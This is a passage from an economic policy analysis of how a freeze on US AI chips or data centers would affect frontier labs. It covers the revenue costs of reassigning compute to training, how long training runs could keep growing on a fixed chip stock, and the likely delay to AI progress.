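The actual loss from a small cut would be lower, because a lab can choose which customers to limit. It would start with the work that earns least per chip, such as free accounts or jobs sold at a discount because they can wait. Anthropic's roughly 40 million smaller customers bring in 26% of its revenue, and about 11,900 larger ones bring in the rest. Anthropic estimates that customers who break its rules contributed 5 to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If their share of the roughly one million H100e serving customers matches their share of revenue, shutting them all out would free 50,000 to 70,000 H100e.

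With a much larger run, a lab would have less choice about which customers to take compute from. Suppose it enlarged the run from 200,000 to one million H100e and took the extra 800,000 from average customers for three months. Anthropic would lose about $12 billion, or 71% of its third-quarter revenue, and OpenAI $5.4 billion, or 43% of a quarter's revenue.

### What recommender systems earn

Meta had about 830,000 H100e at the end of 2025 that did not serve its frontier lab, and most of them probably supported recommender systems. Its advertising business brings in about $200 billion a year, or $240,000 for each of these H100e, which is four times what Anthropic earns per H100e. Meta would lose far less than this average for each chip it moved, because it would still sell advertisements using smaller models to choose them.

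Meta's growth in 2025 gives a better upper estimate. Meta added about 520,000 H100e for these uses during the year, and its annual advertising revenue rose by roughly $40 billion. If the extra chips had caused all of that growth, each H100e would have added about $77,000 a year. But some of the growth came from more users and stronger demand from advertisers.

Meta's statements suggest a smaller effect. In July 2025, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors that a new recommendation model for advertisements had increased conversions (purchases and other actions that advertisers want) by about 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook. A gain of 3 to 5% on $200 billion is $6 to $10 billion a year. If moving half of the 830,000 H100e undid a gain of that size, Meta would lose $14,000 to $24,000 a year per chip moved. It might lose more, since the chips also support many other models.

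Google similarly claims that advertisers who switch on AI Max, a set of AI features for search campaigns, typically get 14% more conversions at a similar cost. But that figure covers only advertisers who choose AI Max, and Google doesn't say how many chips it needs. Google's search, advertising and other products outside DeepMind used perhaps 700,000 H100e at the end of 2025, similar to Meta's number, so moving that compute may cost Google a similar amount.

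### From cheapest to dearest

The table ranks the pools by the business that their owners would lose. The rental values run from $1.50 to $2.74 per H100e-hour.

| Pool | Loss per H100e-year | Loss for the 200,000-chip run | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab's idle inference chips at night | Close to zero | Close to zero | Available for only part of the day |
| Lab experiments | No sales; $13,000–24,000 of rental value | No sales; $0.7–1.2 billion of rental value | Slower research |
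| Free users | Little at first | Little at first | Fewer future subscribers and less advertising income |
| Chips rented to cloud customers | $13,000–24,000 | $0.7–1.2 billion | Damages for breach of contract |
| A lab's paying customers | $27,000–60,000 | $1.3–3.0 billion | Customers who don't return |
| Recommender systems | $14,000–77,000 | $0.7–3.8 billion | A weaker advertising business |

The order of the last two rows is uncertain. Reassigning the first of Meta's recommender chips might well cost less than reassigning the chips Anthropic uses for paying customers, but reassigning most of Meta's recommender chips would cost far more.

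Experiments rank near the top because customers don't pay for them, but they might still be worth more to a lab than the sales it would lose by reassigning some other pools. In early 2026, Anthropic rationed customers' access even though a research chip might have earned tens of thousands of dollars a year by serving them, which suggests that it valued the chip's use in research at least that much.

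A lab that divides its chips well will keep moving them until one more chip would be worth as much in research as in serving customers. It would then lose the least value by taking chips for a larger training run from both, starting with the least promising experiments and the least profitable customers. A final run may be a better use of research chips than the experiments it displaces, especially once those experiments have found improvements that the lab hasn't yet used in a large model.

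### Costs that outlast the run

A customer who leaves during a three-month run may stay away for years. Software companies can switch between models quickly, as the human-resources firm Rippling did in 2026. In May, Anthropic's models handled 57% of the coding work of Rippling's engineers and OpenAI's handled 16%, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity*. By late October, OpenAI's models handled more of the work than Anthropic's. OpenAI's low prices caused the switch, but a customer who couldn't get enough Claude capacity could leave as easily.

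When customers leave, the company also loses any later growth in their spending. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September, meaning existing customers as a group spent nine times as much as a year earlier. Another ninefold increase is unlikely, especially since Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%. But even if a customer's spending would only have doubled over the following year, losing that customer would cost much more than the sales missed during the run. Improved models could win some customers back.

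How quickly revenue would fall depends on how customers pay. Anthropic gets 79% of its revenue from usage charges, which fall as soon as it serves less. OpenAI got more than 65% of its revenue from subscriptions in the first quarter of 2026, so it could tighten usage limits and keep collecting fees until subscribers cancelled.

Breach penalties are a small problem for a lab with few long contracts. Anthropic's contracted work had grown to $13.8 billion by the end of September, but that was only about 20% of its annualized third-quarter revenue.

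A cloud company that took back rented chips would face much larger claims. American courts usually award the extra cost of replacing what the customer lost, though contracts often limit the amount. If a customer was paying $1.50 per H100e-hour and had to pay $2.74 elsewhere, the difference on a million H100e would be about $11 billion for each year left on the contract. During a freeze, the customer might find no replacement at any price and also claim for lost business.

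Losing sales can also make it harder for a lab to raise money. Anthropic's operations produced $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, an average of $2.2 billion a quarter. Losing $3 billion of sales in one quarter would more than cancel that quarterly average. The company could afford the loss, since in September it had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit, against $69.8 billion of commitments due within a year. But most of that money came from investors. Financing brought in $110.8 billion in the first half of the year, compared with $3.9 billion from operations.

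Investors have been paying for expected growth. Sacra puts Anthropic's value at $1.5 trillion, about 19 times its annualized revenue of $80 billion. If investors treated a $3 billion quarterly loss of revenue as permanent and kept the same ratio, they would value the company at about $225 billion less. They would react less strongly if they expected the run to produce a much better model. A strict freeze would also reduce the lab's need for money, because the lab couldn't spend what it had set aside for new data centers.

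### How a freeze changes the calculation

If demand for AI kept growing after a freeze stopped new chips from arriving, labs could ration customers or charge them more. The revenue a lab lost by serving fewer users would depend on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1%.

Suppose that a lab always sets its price so that demand just fills the chips it has left. With *N* chips serving users and a constant elasticity, revenue is proportional to *N*^(1 − 1/ε). If the lab moves 20% of those chips to training, then:

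- With an elasticity of 0.5, the price rises by 56% and revenue rises by 25%.
- With an elasticity of 1, the price rises by 25% and revenue doesn't change.
- With an elasticity of 2, the price rises by 12% and revenue falls by 11%.
- With an elasticity of 5, the price rises by 5% and revenue falls by 16%.

If customers would leave at the slightest price increase, the lab can't charge more and loses the full 20%. The earlier lost-sales figures assume this, so they are probably too high for a freeze in which every lab is short of chips.

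Growth in demand raises the revenue a lab can earn. Suppose a lab has annual revenue of $68 billion (Anthropic's third-quarter rate) and faces an elasticity of 2. If demand doubles while the number of chips stays fixed, the lab can charge 41% more and earn $96 billion. It could instead move half of its inference chips to training, charge twice the original price, and still earn $68 billion.

The lab's revenue doesn't fall in that example, but it gives up $28 billion that it could have earned by using all its chips for inference. Without the growth in demand, the same move would have cost $20 billion. Scarcity therefore raises the cost of the move by 41%, measured against the most the lab could earn, but also lets the lab pay its original bills with half the chips.

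A lab that tries to maximize profit over the next year or two will care most about the higher cost per chip, so it will keep more chips on inference as prices rise, unless it expects a larger model to bring in even more. A lab that needs only enough revenue to pay its rent and staff, and puts the rest of its effort into better models, will care more that it can now earn that revenue with fewer chips. Frontier labs have mostly behaved like the second kind so far, spending heavily on research while making losses or small profits.

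Competition could keep labs from raising prices. A lab that cuts service on its own will lose customers to rivals with spare chips, as Rippling's switch suggests. Under a strict freeze, rivals would soon run out of spare chips too, unless they took some from research. A rival that did so could win customers while the first lab trained its larger model. Data centers abroad and smaller open-weight models would also limit how much American labs could charge.

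Scarce chips don't always make AI more expensive to use. GPU rents rose through much of 2026, yet price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Labs were still adding chips and competing for new customers. A lab whose chips were all in use, and which couldn't add more, would have much less reason to offer discounts because it couldn't serve the new customers.

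Who gains from scarcity depends on how long a lab's leases run. A lab with years left on its contracts keeps paying the old rent while its own prices rise, so it can afford to move more chips to training. A lab on short leases would pay more at each renewal, and much of its extra revenue would go to the chips' owners. Anthropic's third-quarter loss shows how quickly expensive short-term compute can absorb a lab's profits.

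More efficient models and software could offset some of the scarcity. If each chip could serve twice as many users, a lab could serve its current customers with half the chips. SemiAnalysis attributes the nearly fourfold rise in Anthropic's revenue per megawatt to a combination of better hardware, software and models. A strict freeze would stop the hardware improvements, while a buildings-only freeze would let them continue and free older chips for training sooner.

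## How long could training runs keep growing on a fixed stock of chips?

If a strict freeze began at the end of 2026, OpenAI would probably have enough chips to keep its training runs growing at the historical rate until the second half of 2027. The slowdown in overall AI progress is harder to estimate because it depends on whether researchers can keep improving algorithms without more compute.

### Years of growth

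A run that grows by a factor *g* every year uses up its headroom in:

years of growth = ln(headroom) ÷ ln(*g*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For example, half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was 870,000 H100e, so a run on 200,000 H100e that could expand into all of it had a headroom of 4.4. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so the run could have kept growing for ln(4.4) ÷ ln(5), or 0.9 years.

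| Pool, end of 2025 | Millions of H100e | Headroom | Years at 5-fold growth | At 3-fold | At 2-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of OpenAI's fleet | 0.87 | 4.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| All of OpenAI's fleet | 1.74 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| All five labs' fleets | 6.1 | 31 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| All AI chips in the United States | 10 | 50 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 5.6 |

If training runs grow fivefold a year, doubling the number of chips extends that growth by only five months, so an estimate of a lab's fleet can be off by a factor of two without changing the answer much. The growth rate matters more. A lab that only doubled the size of its runs each year could continue more than twice as long on the same chips.

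The last two rows are upper bounds that no lab could reach in practice. To use all five labs' fleets, five competitors would have to stop serving users and doing research, and give every chip to a single model. The national figure also includes chips used to rank advertisements, chips that other customers have rented for years, and chips poorly suited to pretraining. If a lab could use 30% of the American stock, its training runs could grow fivefold a year for 1.7 years, instead of the 2.4 years possible with the whole stock.

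### Starting from late 2026

Fleets have grown a lot since the end of 2025, but so have training runs. The next table starts from the 1-gigawatt run on 1.2 million H100e that a 2027 model might use, and assumes that the chips for that run are installed before the freeze begins. OpenAI's fleet of 5 million H100e is a round figure within a plausible range of 3 to 6 million. The five labs' total assumes that their fleets grew only as fast as the world's stock of chips.

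| Pool, end of 2026 | Millions of H100e | Headroom | Years at 5-fold growth | At 3-fold | At 2-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of OpenAI's fleet | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| All of OpenAI's fleet | 5 | 4.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| All five labs' fleets | 16 | 13 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| All AI chips in the United States | 27 | 23 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

Starting instead from GPT-6 Astra's 250,000 H100e would add about a year to every figure in the fivefold column. But OpenAI probably trained Astra about a year before the gigawatt run would start, so growth would end at about the same date.

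Real training runs grow in steps. A lab that starts one flagship run a year needs five times as many chips each time to stay on trend, and OpenAI's whole fleet would be only 4.2 times the size of the gigawatt run. OpenAI could therefore do one more generation, slightly below the trend, if it stopped all other uses of its chips for three months. With half its fleet, it could do a run about twice the size of the gigawatt run, but no larger.

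Chip failures would hardly change these times. If 5% of the chips failed every year and nobody replaced them, the times at fivefold growth would be about 3% shorter.

### Longer runs

Extending a run from three months to nine triples its compute, which is worth 0.7 years of fivefold growth.

Labs have been lengthening their training runs for years, but they may not be able to do so for much longer. Epoch AI studied 38 large language models released since 2020 and projected that training times would reach the useful limit of about nine months in May 2027, with a 90% range of August 2025 to September 2029.

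A strict freeze would raise the limit on run length, because developers would have no better chips to wait for. With hardware progress removed from Epoch's calculation and algorithms still improving threefold a year, the best length is 1/ln(3) years, or about 11 months. If algorithmic progress slowed to twofold a year, it would be about 17 months.

But the nine-month run, which has three times as much compute as the three-month one, also finishes six months later. By then, the fivefold annual trend would have risen by a factor of 2.2. Relative to the trend at that point, the longer run is only 1.3 times as large, which is worth about two months of growth. Longer runs could therefore produce larger models during a freeze, but they would do little to keep progress on schedule.

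### New chips in old buildings

Under a buildings-only freeze, owners could still get more computing from their existing power supply by installing newer chips. Epoch AI's figures for power per chip imply that a megawatt of IT power supports about 690 H100e with H100s and about 1,200 with GB200s. Nvidia's Rubin should reach roughly 2,500, based on its announced speed and power. A hall that holds 100,000 H100s could hold about 360,000 H100e of Rubin chips on the same electricity.

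The gain for the country as a whole would be smaller, because most of its capacity is already fairly new. The 27 million H100e projected for the end of 2026 need about 25 gigawatts. The same power would support about 63 million H100e of Rubin chips, or 2.3 times as many. If the United States kept buying chips at the rate projected for late 2026, it would take about two years to replace them all, so capacity would grow roughly 1.5-fold a year.

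When the stock grows by a factor *s* every year, the formula becomes:

years of growth = ln(headroom) ÷ ln(*g* ÷ *s*)

With *s* = 1.5, OpenAI's whole fleet could sustain fivefold growth in training for 1.2 years instead of 0.9. Replacement makes a bigger difference after a lab has used up its headroom, because the lab could still enlarge its runs by about half every year until it had no old chips left to replace. Under a strict freeze, it could enlarge them only by making them longer.

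Owners could afford some of this replacement. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance every year since 2023. But replacement would probably be slower than calculated. Halls built for air-cooled servers need new cooling and wiring before they can take racks that draw more than 100 kilowatts, and a freeze might ban some of that work. Owners would also be scrapping chips that customers still wanted to rent, or selling them abroad.

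### Rising demand from customers

All these estimates assume that training can take a growing share of the fleet, but customers' demand for compute would be growing too. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold.

To estimate supply, Epoch imagined that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips were serving Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model with a trillion parameters. For each stage of answering a request, it calculated whether arithmetic or reading memory would take longer, then adjusted the results to match 111 benchmark runs on real hardware. The estimate depends heavily on how much text each request includes. With 8,000 tokens of input, the chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion output tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens, which is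 common in long programming sessions, they could produce only 500 million.

Epoch estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. The range comes from assuming that all of the about 14 million software engineers who use AI daily used it as heavily as employees at Meta or Apple. So there was plenty of capacity for short requests, but possibly already too little for long ones.

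A strict freeze would stop compute supply from growing through new hardware. Even if capacity were five times demand on the first day, demand growing tenfold a year would use up the surplus in ln(5) ÷ ln(10) years, or about eight months.

The tenfold figure is unreliable, though, because it comes from counts of all tokens that Google and other providers process. Those counts combine large and small models, and they grew while many prices were falling. During a freeze, higher prices would limit demand, and some customers would switch to smaller models, which keep getting better. Epoch expects the largest models to be used for work that justifies a high price, such as programming. The demand that competes with training for chips would therefore grow more slowly than the tenfold figure implies, but it would come from the customers who pay the most.

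### Experiments or a bigger final run?

A lab that didn't want to turn customers away could take the chips from its own research. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicted a similar shift even without a freeze. It argued that labs' total compute would soon grow more slowly, because bigger projects take longer to build, but that training runs could still grow fivefold for another one to two years by taking a larger share. It also warned that labs would find it harder to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

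A rough calculation shows that the loss from pausing experiments grows quickly with the length of the run. Suppose OpenAI's final run takes over all 2.5 million H100e in R&D, which makes it 2.1 times as large as the gigawatt run, and experiments stop until it ends. Suppose also that experiments normally make algorithms three times as efficient every year. The lab would lose a factor of 3^0.25, or 1.3, in algorithmic progress during a three-month run. During a nine-month run it would lose a factor of 2.3, which is more than the factor of 2.1 it gained from the extra chips.

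The loss would mostly affect the next model, since a lab fixes many of its methods before a run starts. It would also be smaller than this in practice, because a lab would keep its most promising experiments going and could learn from competitors. Still, moving all the research chips to training makes sense for a few months at most.

A bigger final run may also make the remaining experiments less useful. Researchers often need to test an idea at close to full scale, because some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) therefore counts the near-frontier experiments a lab can run, a number proportional to the lab's research compute divided by its training compute.

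With 2.5 million H100e for R&D and 1.2 million in the final run, OpenAI would have 1.3 million left for experiments, so the ratio of experiment compute to final-run compute would be 1.1. If the final run grew to 2 million, only 500,000 would be left and the ratio would fall to 0.25. Enlarging the run by two thirds would therefore cut the number of near-frontier experiments by more than three quarters.

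### Can researchers make up for missing compute?

If labs couldn't buy more chips, they could spend more on researchers, or on AI agents that do research. Whether this would help depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, adding labor can keep research growing on a fixed amount of compute, but if it is 0, extra labor achieves nothing without extra compute.

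Whitfill and Wu estimated this elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as compute became cheaper relative to salaries between 2014 and 2024. If research depends on the total amount of compute, the elasticity is 2.58, so labor is a good substitute. If it depends instead on the number of near-frontier experiments, the elasticity is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0, so labor is a poor substitute.

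The data can't show which is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI's breakdown for the same year suggests that final runs took only about a tenth of R&D compute, which would mean that research used far more than they assumed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed a lot over time.

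A freeze wouldn't stop progress even if the elasticity were 0. If final runs stop growing, the compute needed for each near-frontier experiment stops rising, so a lab with a fixed fleet can run the same number every year. It would keep finding improvements, though probably at a falling rate as the easier ideas ran out.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a way to estimate how fast the rate would fall. In their main model, algorithmic efficiency *A* depends on experimental compute *E*:

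d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

A positive β means that each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. If *E* grows at a steady rate, *A* eventually does too, and halving the growth of compute halves the growth of both algorithms and capabilities. If the model also includes human researchers, halving the growth of compute slows the growth of capabilities by 45% instead of 50%.

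Whitfill and colleagues measure capabilities by time horizon, the evaluation group METR's measure of how long humans take to do the software tasks that AI agents can complete with a given reliability. The horizon at 50% reliability doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending forecast, in which compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. On that path, agents would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029.

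In a strict freeze, *E* stops growing altogether. The equation then gives a gradual slowdown. If algorithms were improving threefold a year when the freeze began, and β is 1, their total improvement since that day would be:

| Years into the freeze | Experimental compute keeps growing | Experimental compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 2 | 9-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 3 | 27-fold | 4.3-fold |

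If doubling experiments doubles the speed of progress, the chosen β fits an estimate that Whitfill and colleagues cite for OpenAI. A β of 0.5 would give a milder slowdown, with a sevenfold improvement after three years.

The evidence for the model is thinner than its precise forecasts suggest. Whitfill and colleagues checked it on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. On a logarithmic scale, time horizon rose roughly linearly with compute, with similar slopes in both families. This supports the link between training compute and capability, but the check didn't test whether algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute, the assumption that matters most in a freeze.

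### Do better algorithms need bigger runs?

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a different reason to expect algorithmic progress to slow. An earlier study estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed the major improvements from small models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, all the improvements they tested made only about an eightfold difference.

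Much of the missing progress seems to appear only at larger scales. The transformer needed 8 times less compute than its predecessor to reach modest performance, but 29 times less to reach a higher level. When the results are extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, the transformer and a better balance between model size and data explain 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

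So some of what looks like algorithmic progress may have come from growing compute, which increased the transformer's advantage every year even without new inventions. In a freeze, that part would stop. Labs would also find it harder to discover new methods that help only in runs larger than they could do.

I would be wrong to read this as meaning that algorithmic progress would stop too.

A lab whose stock of chips stopped growing would still be working at the largest scale anyone has reached, so it would keep all the advantages it had gained from that scale. Researchers would also have more reason to look for methods that help without an increase in scale.

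The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, tens of thousands of times fewer than a leading model, so the results depend on extrapolating across that gap. Gundlach and colleagues also left out developments since 2023, including reasoning models. They cite an estimate that the move to reasoning improved models as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, though it used much more compute for inference.

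AI agents that do research are the biggest unknown. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) examines whether AI could improve its own software fast enough for progress to keep accelerating on fixed hardware. The limited data suggest that it couldn't if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but it is unclear whether they must. According to the paper, AI research agents have not yet raised productivity enough for such an acceleration but are probably approaching that level.

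The research agents also need chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labor, experimental compute, inference compute and training compute as separate possible bottlenecks. In a freeze, the last three would all use the same fixed stock of chips, so a lab that ran more research agents would have fewer chips left to test the agents' ideas.

### How much would a freeze delay AI?

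Some opponents of a moratorium argue that even a year's freeze might delay frontier AI by only a few months, because existing data centers would keep running and companies would put their money into better research. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, by Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, also argues that a moratorium might slow growth slightly but wouldn't stop AI development.

A one-year freeze on the stock of chips might set a lab back by about four months. Suppose that without a freeze, training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. When the freeze begins, the lab doubles its final run once by taking 1.2 million H100e from serving customers, and takes none from research. After a year, its effective compute has grown sixfold (2 × 3), which is 2.5 times less than without the freeze. At the old rate, the lab would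 have closed that gap in ln(2.5) ÷ ln(15) years, or four months.

| Length of the freeze | Delay if algorithms keep improving threefold a year | Delay if algorithmic progress slows as in the table above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 months | 6 months |
| 2 years | 11 months | 16 months |
| 3 years | 18 months | 26 months |

The argument gets weaker as the freeze gets longer, because the lab can double its run only once. Doubling it shortens the delay by three months whether the freeze lasts one year or three, and using the whole fleet would shorten the delay by about six months. After that, the lab depends on better algorithms.

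The delays would be much shorter if algorithms are improving faster than threefold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold. At 60-fold, if the freeze didn't affect research, a one-year freeze would cause a two-month delay and a three-year freeze would cause a nine-month delay. The high estimates are harder to reconcile with the view that progress depends on growing compute, but if they are right, chips matter much less than the fivefold trend suggests.

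Some people think a freeze would bind sooner because algorithmic progress itself needs growing compute. They would expect results closer to the last column. Even in that column, the extra delay in the first year is only about two months. The two sides disagree mainly about freezes of two years or more. Nobody has direct evidence about those, because the labs' compute grew rapidly throughout the period the studies cover.

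All the delays assume that growth would otherwise have continued at the old rate, which it may not. Epoch AI points out that once the leading labs have taken over most of the world's compute, they can keep growing fourfold a year only if the industry more than doubles its capital spending every year. That spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. If growth was going to slow anyway, a long freeze would delay progress by less than the table shows.

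Companies could also build data centers abroad. Purser notes that construction continued in neighboring countries when Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022, and that Middle Eastern capacity is projected to grow from 1 gigawatt to 3.3 within five years. But the extra 2.3 gigawatts would hold only 3 to 6 million H100e, compared with about 17 million that the United States probably added in 2026. A freeze would presumably speed up foreign projects, unless it came with export controls like those in the current bill. Even so, gigawatt-scale sites take about two years to build, and by then American labs would have used up their headroom.

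### What if labs put customers first?

Labs might also respond to a freeze by training less. Chips were already scarce in April 2026, when the newsletter FutureParty reported that rents for Nvidia's Blackwell chips had nearly doubled. In a freeze, customers would offer even more for each chip, and a lab with shareholders to satisfy might move chips from research to serving customers. Much of the compute that could have gone to training would then go to inference.

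This could slow progress considerably. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* compares two labs whose R&D compute is held fixed, one of them after a tenfold cut. The lab with the cut progresses about six times more slowly, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The same equations imply that a lab that gave half of its R&D chips to customers would progress about 1.7 times more slowly than if it kept them all and added none. The estimate is rough because it relies partly on a poll of AI researchers about how much experiments matter.

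But giving up research wouldn't satisfy customers for long. If half of a lab's chips serve users and demand grows tenfold a year, demand would fill the other half in about four months. The lab would then have to ration its service or raise prices anyway, with no new models coming. Anthropic chose to ration in early 2026, but a lab that was short of cash, or whose investors had lost patience, might move its research chips to serving customers instead.

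### After a freeze ends

A delay during a freeze might not be permanent. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple possibilities for a lab that pauses bigger training runs and later resumes them. Its progress could continue at the old rate from where it stopped, so the whole delay remains, or it could jump to where it would have been without the pause. AI Impacts expects something in between.

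After a strict freeze, the speed of the catch-up would depend largely on finding space for new chips, because chip makers would have kept improving their designs and labs would have had years to find better algorithms and save money. Owners could start replacing old chips in existing data centers within months, which by itself could more than double national capacity. New gigawatt-scale sites would take about two years, or less where builders had stopped halfway.
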